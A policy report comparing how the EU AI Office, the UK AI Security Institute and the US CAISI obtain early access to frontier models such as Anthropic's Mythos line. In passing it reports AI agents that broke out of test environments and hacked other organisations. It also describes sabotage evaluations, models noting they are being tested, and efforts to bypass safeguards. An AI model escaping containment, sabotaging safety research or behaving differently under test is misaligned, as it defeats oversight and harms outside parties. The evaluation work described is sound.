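# Early access to frontier AI models for the EU AI Office, compared with the British and American institutes

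## Three public bodies and what early access to a model means

Developers of the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sometimes let a government body test a model before they release it. British and American institutes get this access by agreement. The European Union's counterpart, the AI Office, differs because it also enforces a law on the companies whose models it would test. The difference drew attention after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered the model so capable of cyberattacks that it let only selected partners use it. About a week later, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published test results for the model, but no EU body had confirmed having access.

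The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute thought would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the testers could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended one. They also did not give the date their access began, so it is unclear whether they started before 7 April. In either case, the public could not use the model when they tested it.

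There was much less to report from the EU. POLITICO asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked but had not been able to test it. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, in its *NCSC statement on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model for defensive cyber security purposes*, described the model as "currently unavailable for independent testing". ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to comment. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic, but the question of whether it had Mythos went unanswered. No EU access was publicly known in April, though the lack of an answer does not establish that the AI Office had none.

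### The British, American and European bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It describes itself as a research organisation that tests leading models before and after release, informs British and allied policymakers of its findings, and funds research on making AI safer. It has a budget of £66 million a year. It cannot fine a developer or stop a release. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, wrote that the institute is not a regulator and that the decision to release stays with the developer. The institute intended its evaluations as early warnings, not as certificates of safety.

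Its American counterpart was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most documents about its testing use the older name, CAISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made the centre the industry's main government contact for testing. It was to reach voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate risks to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The statement lists no power to fine or to block a release. Shortly before, Lutnick had said of model testing,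 "We're not going to regulate it," in a speech quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Under that mandate, CAISI is also to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The same words appear in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which sets out the mandate under the new name. The text does not mention a particular foreign law, though the EU's AI Act is an obvious candidate. So an American developer that gives CAISI a model is dealing with a body instructed to take the industry's side against some foreign rules.

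Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months. The director of NIST has overseen it since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

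The AI Office is a different sort of institution, a part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, whose main job is to implement and enforce the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it inside the directorate-general that handles digital policy. For the most capable models, it enforces the Act across the whole EU. It investigates possible breaches and prepares decisions, but the Commission takes those decisions and holds the legal powers, even where people speak loosely of the AI Office using them. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these powers include demanding information, requesting access to a model to evaluate it, requiring a company to reduce a risk, and fining it up to 3% of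 its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the company withdraw it.

Besides enforcing rules, the AI Office is responsible for promoting AI in European industry and working with similar institutions abroad, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. It also develops its own methods for testing models. Its formal remit covers much of what the UK AISI does, but the British institute cannot impose a fine when a model does badly in a test.

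Most news about European access mentions ENISA, which is not one of the three bodies compared here. It advises EU institutions and member states on cybersecurity and helps them respond to attacks. It does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models, and the 2024 decision that created the AI Office left the responsibilities of the EU's other agencies unchanged. Headlines blur this distinction. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) is about ENISA, which gained access in September 2026 to Mythos 5, a later model in the same line. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that the agency was testing it alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The announcement probably added to the confusion because it came from the Commission. ENISA's access to a model does not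 give the AI Office any right to evaluate it.

### What counts as access

Pre-deployment access is access that a developer gives an outside body before releasing a model, so that the body can test it. Reports that a government "has access" to a model often leave out the timing, the purpose, or both. At least four different things are called "access".

Sometimes a developer sends a regulator its own test results, or explains in meetings how a model works, but doesn't let anyone in government run it. The BSI was in this position in April 2026. Documents can contain a great deal that an outside tester would never discover, such as how the developer trained the model, but the regulator has to take the developer's test results on trust.

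Access for evaluation lets a body run the model and measure its capabilities, its risks and the strength of its safeguards. The UK AISI's work on Mythos Preview is an example. The testers choose the questions, and their findings can contradict the developer's.

Access for cyber defence has another aim, which is to find and repair weaknesses in computer systems, whether the body's own or other people's. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which started with more than forty organisations, may use Mythos only for defensive purposes, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. ENISA got its access through this programme. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported in June that this was about to happen. OpenAI described its offer to the Commission in similar terms. George Osborne, the former British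 chancellor who led the talks for the company, said that the idea was to see that European institutions and utilities "are properly defended", as quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Defence and evaluation overlap, because a defender who spends weeks with a model will learn a good deal about it. But a defender needs to know which weaknesses the model can find in a given network, while an evaluator also needs to know what the model would do for an attacker and whether its safeguards would hold.

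Finally, officials can get access as ordinary customers. Once a model is on sale, they can open an account and start testing it the same day, without a special agreement. By then it is too late for their tests to influence the release.

The word "before" has also become less clear. When a developer gives a model to forty partners months before releasing it to everyone, a government body that joins in between gets access before the public but after the partners. In such cases, the useful facts are the date, who already had the model, and what the body was allowed to do with it.

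How much a tester learns also depends on what the developer provides. With the public interface (the chat window or software connection that customers use), a tester sends requests and reads replies. This shows what an ordinary user could get out of the model and whether its safeguards stop a harmful request. It is a poor way to measure the model's capabilities, because if the model refuses to plan a break-in, the tester does not know whether it could have planned one.

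Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some of what gets through, but they can give testers a copy without some or all of these safeguards. By comparing that copy with the normal one, testers can measure both the model's underlying ability and how much the safeguards hold back. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, confirms that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. The announcement does not mention the deeper kinds of access.

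The amount of use a tester is allowed also matters. The UK AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in each attempt at its simulated attacks, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. A tester with a small allowance would have underestimated what the model could do.

Testers learn more if they also have access to the model's internal reasoning and logs. Many current models write out their working before they answer, and customers often see only a summary of it. With the full text and a record of every action, a tester can check, for example, whether the model solved a problem or found the answer in a file that the testers forgot to remove. The model may also have written that it was probably in a test, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The written reasoning does not always accurately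 describe how the model reached its answer, but without it the tester can judge only the outcome.

The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. A body that holds them can run the model on its own machines, examine its inner workings, and retrain it to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed. It can also keep its test questions secret from the developer. This matters to the UK AISI, which, as techUK noted, keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can tailor a model to them. But anyone who steals the weights has a working copy of the model, so a developer has good reason to ask how well a public body would guard them.

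A public body can have deep access to a model without having early access. In 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Z.ai had already published the weights, so anyone, including CAISI, could download them.

### The AI Act's terms and dates

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. It classifies the most advanced of these as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over an AI.

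The Act presumes that a model belongs in the category if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand processors, each doing a million billion operations a second, would need just under twelve days to do that many. This is only a presumption because the number of operations does not directly measure how dangerous a model is. A company can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold.

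Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it and places it on the market. A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of business, and many of a provider's duties depend on that event. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told POLITICO that the EU was on the sidelines in April 2026 because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the market. Her explanation may be too simple, since the Commission's guidelines count some internal use of a model as placing it on the market.

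Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most advanced models have had to notify the Commission of them, and to assess and reduce their systemic risks. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties only on 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. It still prefers to work this way.

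Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eight months into that year. The Commission could not yet order the company to hand over a model or fine it for refusing, whatever duties the company then had towards the EU. By October the Commission had those powers, and it sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents at both companies had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, and Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January.

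## How the British and American institutes get models before release

Developers first promised the UK AISI early access in a political pledge, and later signed agreements with both the British and American institutes. Under this arrangement, the UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. In September, Anthropic withheld a later model, Mythos 5.1, from the UK AISI, and it emerged that the White House wanted American officials to see new models first.

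### The British agreements

The British arrangement dates from November 2023, when the government held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, leading developers and a group of governments agreed that governments should help to test the most advanced models before and after release. The pledge had no legal force and did not specify which models it covered, how long testers would have or what kind of access they would get.

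Those gaps soon caused trouble. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that developers wanted to know which tests the institute would run, how long they would take and how the feedback would work. In April POLITICO reported that most of the leading developers were still not giving the institute their newest models before release.

Access improved that summer. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June. In the autumn, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and then OpenAI's o1. They had each model only briefly before its release, and they published their results in November and December, when customers were already using the models.

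During 2025 the British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such memoranda record what the two sides intend to do and are not normally legally binding. The AI Security Institute studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but that figure doesn't separate the models it had access to before release from those it tested afterwards.

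### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements stayed in place when the institute became CAISI and took on a new mission in 2025, but CAISI renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson described the two older partnerships as "ongoing", so CAISI then had agreements with five developers.

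By that time CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading unreleased models, according to NIST. Besides safety, the agreements are meant to support information sharing, encourage developers to improve their products, and help the government understand how American AI compares with other countries'. Specialists from other agencies can join an evaluation and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. A developer that gives CAISI a model should therefore expect people outside the Commerce Department to work with it.

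The centre's newest name, CAISSI, follows a wider change in vocabulary and has little to do with this. The federal government now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

### What happens in a voluntary test

An agreement gives an institute a general basis for testing a developer's models, including future ones. The two sides still have to settle what to test, with what kind of access and for how long.

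CAISI's agreements concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical risks, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. The UK AISI tests for these risks too and also studies loss of human control. In one set of tests, it simulated the inside of an AI company and gave models safety research to do, to see whether they would sabotage the work. Developers increasingly use their own models for such research, and a model that did it badly on purpose could make later models less safe without anyone noticing.

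The developer then supplies the model, often with access and information that customers don't get. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers systems from several stages of development, configurations unavailable to the public, and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The researchers also received early safeguards and data on Anthropic's classifiers, or filters, and tried to bypass them.

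A model that arrives this early may not be finished. The developer can keep training it while the institute tests a snapshot, a copy saved at one point in training. The results apply to the snapshot, and the released version may be more capable or have different safeguards.

The time available for testing depends largely on when the developer wants to release the model. An American executive order of June 2026 limits one form of government access to 30 days. Even a month can be short, because testers have to repeat each task several times to estimate how often a model succeeds, and a single attempt at a long task can take tens of millions of tokens.

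When the testers find a weakness, they report it to the developer, who decides what to do about it. Anthropic said that findings from government tests had led it to change its defences. In the same month, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. CAISI had studied the product before its release, but it found the flaws in the released version. Testing after release can still be useful, though a developer has more room to change a model's safeguards before launch.

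The public sees only some of the results. The UK AISI publishes reports on selected models. NIST gave the number of CAISI's evaluations without listing the models or the findings. Developers often summarise outside tests in a system card, the document they publish about a new model's abilities and risks, but they choose what goes into the card.

It is less clear who may remove material from an institute's own report before publication. NIST's announcement of the May agreements does not mention redaction. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, the executive order attaches conditions to the government's access, including protection of the developer's intellectual property, limits on use and a duty of nondisclosure. Those conditions probably make it harder for officials to publish an unfavourable result in any detail.

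### The Mythos Preview tests

The UK AISI ran sabotage tests on "pre-release snapshots" of two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, so it probably had some version of Mythos Preview before the announcement on 7 April.

The cyber evaluation had two parts. One was a set of capture-the-flag tasks, which test skills one at a time and range from a level for people with some technical knowledge to expert level. On the two hardest levels, the testers gave each model five runs with up to 50 million tokens. Mythos Preview's 73% success rate was on the expert-level tasks.

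Real attacks involve many steps across several machines, so the institute also built simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, including the 32-step corporate network. The testers gave the model access to this network and told it to attack. The results therefore measure what Mythos Preview could do when directed to attack, but not whether it would attack a network unprompted.

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across its ten attempts at this network, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to the AI Security Institute. Three of Mythos Preview's attempts were complete runs, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. Those seven got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did on average, so much of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three complete runs.

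If a model finishes 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). The result shows that Mythos Preview could complete the simulation, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model would do so.

The model could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates technology that controls industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that come before the industrial ones, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Both ranges were also easier than real targets because they had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off a security alarm. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended business networks once someone had given it a way in. It plans to add defences to future ranges because undefended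 ones will soon be too easy to be useful for comparing the best models.

A month later the institute tested a newer snapshot of the same model, which completed the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the corporate network could be partly luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. Both snapshots were called Mythos Preview, so anyone who relied on the April figures in June would have been using results for an older and apparently weaker version.

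The institute also shortened its estimate of how long models' cyber capabilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. That raises the implied growth from nearly threefold a year to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though two models are too few to show whether the pace had changed permanently. If progress is anywhere near this fast, capabilities will have advanced considerably by the time a public body gets a model three months late.

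### Whether American access is still voluntary

Early access in the United States is voluntary in law. The executive order of June 2026 instructs officials to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". It also instructs them to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or clearance, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*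 (2026).

The order allows this review to build on CAISI's evaluations. But the framework is separate from CAISI's agreements, and it lets the White House and other agencies help decide what happens after a test.

In the summer of 2026 the US government asked for much more than testing. In June two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners the government had approved. A source told Axios about the request, and Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI did begin with a limited release.

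In the same month, the government ordered temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. Anthropic had to comply with the order. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July.

Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported that the framework would cover only closed models, whose developers keep control of the weights. Closed models include the main models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CNBC then reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners, including the members of Project Glasswing. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according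 to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Because the framework is secret, outsiders do not know exactly which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If CNBC's sources are right, the phrase "de facto" seems fair for the choice of partners. It fits testing less well, since the developers had been giving CAISI models for almost two years before the order. But a company deciding whether to refuse a request in August knew that the government had restricted the export of two models in June, so it's hard to call that choice entirely free. It is unclear how the government would respond to a refusal.

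### How the UK AISI lost and regained access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, only to approved partners in Project Glasswing. This version had looser safeguards than Anthropic's general products, as Kelly (2026) noted in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let the UK AISI test the model before release, although comparable American organisations had access. The newspaper also reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, as summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In public, Anthropic gave no reason for its decision.

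The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A spokesperson said that the institute still worked closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and pointed out that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. This supported the milder interpretation, that Anthropic had made a one-off decision about an unusually sensitive model.

British officials were more worried in private, fearing that American developers were becoming protectionist and aligning themselves with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected this to continue. He argued that the American government increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and might come to regard a British-led network of testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He thought that a British strategy relying on the institute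 for more than another two years was "unserious".

Others cared more about what the episode meant for safety. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and said that the UK AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI. If he is right, American tests are not a full substitute for British ones. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing compulsory, because an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth".

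Two weeks later, POLITICO reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said that the aim was to secure American systems before allies received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

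This makes a single decision by Anthropic an unlikely explanation. The company had already said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. GPT-6 Astra is not necessarily a counterexample, because the White House wanted to go first, and the British could still test a model before launch if the Americans finished early enough. The request may not have applied to Mythos 5.1, though. POLITICO reported it more than three weeks after that model's release, and only the official's remark about "every new frontier model" suggests that it already applied then.

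The request also covered models much less restricted than Mythos. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked the companies to keep these models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Neither company confirmed this.

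The Trump administration dropped the request in October. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, and The Straits Times carried a Reuters account of it in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, said that the institute would keep its early access. According to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026), he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but when Bloomberg pressed him on whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

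Anthropic's next restricted model, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November, and this time the UK AISI got a pre-release version. The institute described tests of that version in a December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The report is good evidence that Anthropic resumed sharing models after the White House reversed its position, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI and Google gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 before release. The British still have no legal right to any of these models.

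## What developers have offered European bodies, model by model

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered models to EU bodies. The Commission has confirmed access only for ENISA, which Anthropic limited to defensive use of its model. There is no public case of the AI Office testing a model before its release, though it may have done so without disclosing it. Much of the reporting from these months relied on unnamed officials, and some of it described offers of access as access already granted.

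### Mythos Preview in April and May

Of the eight national agencies POLITICO asked, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said within days of the 7 April announcement that the agency had not been able to test Mythos, according to *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026).

The AI Office was already talking to Anthropic under the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that developers can use to show they meet their AI Act duties. On 17 April a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the two sides were discussing Anthropic's models, including cyber models not yet available in the EU. He said the Code obliged the company to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (quoted in RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission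 says*). His statement left open whether anyone at the Commission had used the model.

At a hearing of the European Parliament's internal market committee on 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, confirmed that her office had held talks with Anthropic but that they had not led to access to Mythos, IAPP reported. This is the best evidence about the AI Office, because its director was speaking on the record. She also said that "our analysis of the model" had found significant capabilities. Without access, that analysis must have relied on documents, conversations and other people's tests.

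Anthropic did not attend the hearing, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Others who attended were fairly calm about the lack of access. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, pointed out that companies were already using less sophisticated models to find and repair their own weaknesses. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, said the discussion was about a whole group of upcoming models, not only Mythos. Regnier was firmer, saying that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos.

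Members of the European Parliament were also pressing for access, but for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In May, 30 of them from six political groups, worried about hacking tools, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, to request it, according to The Next Web.

### OpenAI's offer of GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April. On 7 May it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). On 11 May OpenAI offered the new model to the EU.

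The offer was part of OpenAI's EU Cyber Action Plan, which George Osborne, who heads the company's work with governments, described in a letter to the Commission and the member states. OpenAI would work with European policymakers, institutions and businesses by giving trusted organisations access to "defensive tools", Landauro reported for Reuters. Unlike Anthropic's first partners, who were mostly American technology companies, OpenAI's intended users were European from the start. They included Deutsche Telekom, BBVA and Telefónica, according to Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos so OpenAI rides to the rescue*.

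OpenAI named the AI Office as a possible recipient. Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model* that access would extend to governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies "such as the EU AI office". Newman and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* that OpenAI planned to offer the office both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

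The Commission was less definite. At a press briefing on 11 May, Regnier welcomed the offer but said that nobody had yet decided which body would get the model. "One step at a time," he said, as quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). He named ENISA, the AI Office and the AI Office's parent department in the Commission, DG Connect, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

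The two sides also gave different reasons for the access. Osborne wrote about defending European institutions and infrastructure. Regnier said access would let the Commission "follow deployment of the model very closely" and address security concerns, which sounds more like supervision. Neither described a test before release. GPT-5.5 was already on sale, so officials could have tried it as ordinary customers, and vetted security teams were already using GPT-5.5-Cyber.

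It isn't clear what the AI Office received in the end, if anything. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (31 July 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had been equipping "EU and national cyber agencies" with its most advanced cyber models, but didn't name the agencies. The article mentions the company's work with CAISI and the UK AISI in connection with external testing, but mentions EU agencies only in connection with cyber defence. It is a short account of the company's policies, not a full list of its testers. But OpenAI wrote it for a European audience two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and would have had good reason to mention any testing by the AI Office that it could discuss.

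### Did the Commission ask for Mythos?

OpenAI's offer made Anthropic look unhelpful by comparison. At the same briefing on 11 May, Regnier said that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. He called them "good exchanges" but said it was too early to speculate about access. When a Bloomberg journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos, Regnier avoided the question, saying only that the result with OpenAI would be "an ideal outcome" for the talks with Anthropic as well.

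His answer matters because much of the coverage, including Raconteur's headline, described a refusal. heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that the EU had been pushing for access since April and that Anthropic had repeatedly cited the risk of misuse as its reason for limiting access. According to Landauro, however, Regnier said the meetings had not yet included any discussion of access. Both accounts could be true if officials had pressed the company in public or through other channels. No written request from the Commission or written refusal from Anthropic is public. Anthropic clearly had not offered the EU access by 11 May, but it is much less clear that it had turned down a request.

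The first report of a specific plan to request access came on 28 May. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Commission officials were due in San Francisco that day to learn more about Mythos and request access for the EU. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* dates the meeting to 29 May. If these reports are right, the Commission requested access, or at least planned to, more than seven weeks after Anthropic announced the model.

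### Anthropic's offer and the American export restriction

Anthropic replied over the following weekend and told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg on 1 June. A source also confirmed the offer to Agence Europe and said that the two sides now had to agree on secure arrangements (Pisonero Hernández, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). In public, Regnier welcomed only "the latest developments on potential future access". An ENISA official told reporters that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch.

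It is also unclear which version Anthropic was offering. On 1 June, Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview. On 9 June, Anthropic released its successor, Mythos 5, to selected partners, and Fable 5, a more restricted version of the same model, to the general public. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the agreement with ENISA as covering Mythos 5, which ENISA eventually received. There is no public evidence that ENISA ever had Mythos Preview.

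According to IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, Anthropic said it worked with the US government, the UK AISI and private testers before launching Fable 5, and that they and its own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. That account does not name an EU body.

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, citing a claimed jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). The order, a Commerce Department export control directive, covered anyone of foreign nationality. In response, Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers but kept its other models running. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that Anthropic's employees outside the United States could not use the two models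 either. While the order was in force, Anthropic could not have given Mythos 5 to ENISA even if the two sides had settled the terms.

Some writers mistook Anthropic's offer of Mythos to ENISA for actual access. On 17 June CEPS, a Brussels think tank, listed ENISA among the organisations with which Anthropic had shared the model. Two weeks later, the Commission said officially that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" after the American export ban, and promised to "intensify" its discussions with the company, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

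The restrictions had ended shortly before, on 30 June according to Techzine. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 at first returned only to approved American organisations. The American decision therefore continued to affect ENISA after the order ended.

The episode probably influenced the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (7 July 2026). Under the plan, the Commission and ENISA were to write a blueprint by the end of the year on how developers could give European organisations access to advanced cyber models. The blueprint would include emergency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdrew access, but it is guidance and puts no new obligations on developers.

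The plan also includes a secure platform on which European organisations can test models for cyber defence. They have to pay their own costs and bring their own access keys, so they still need to get access from each model's developer first.

On 14 July Anthropic finally appeared before the parliament's internal market committee. The committee had asked for Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. He told members that Anthropic welcomed its "constructive conversations" with the AI Office, the Commission and ENISA, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. He also said that Project Glasswing had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and that they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the project's first month. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch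 member, told POLITICO that the company "doesn't care about Europe".

### ENISA's access in September

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it (quoted in *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, The New Indian Express, 2026). This was the first on-record confirmation that an EU body had a Mythos model. Anthropic declined to comment.

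ENISA got access three months after Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its first partners, by Euronews's calculation, and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A little over 100 days had passed since the offer at the end of May, and the American order was in force for fewer than 20 of those days.

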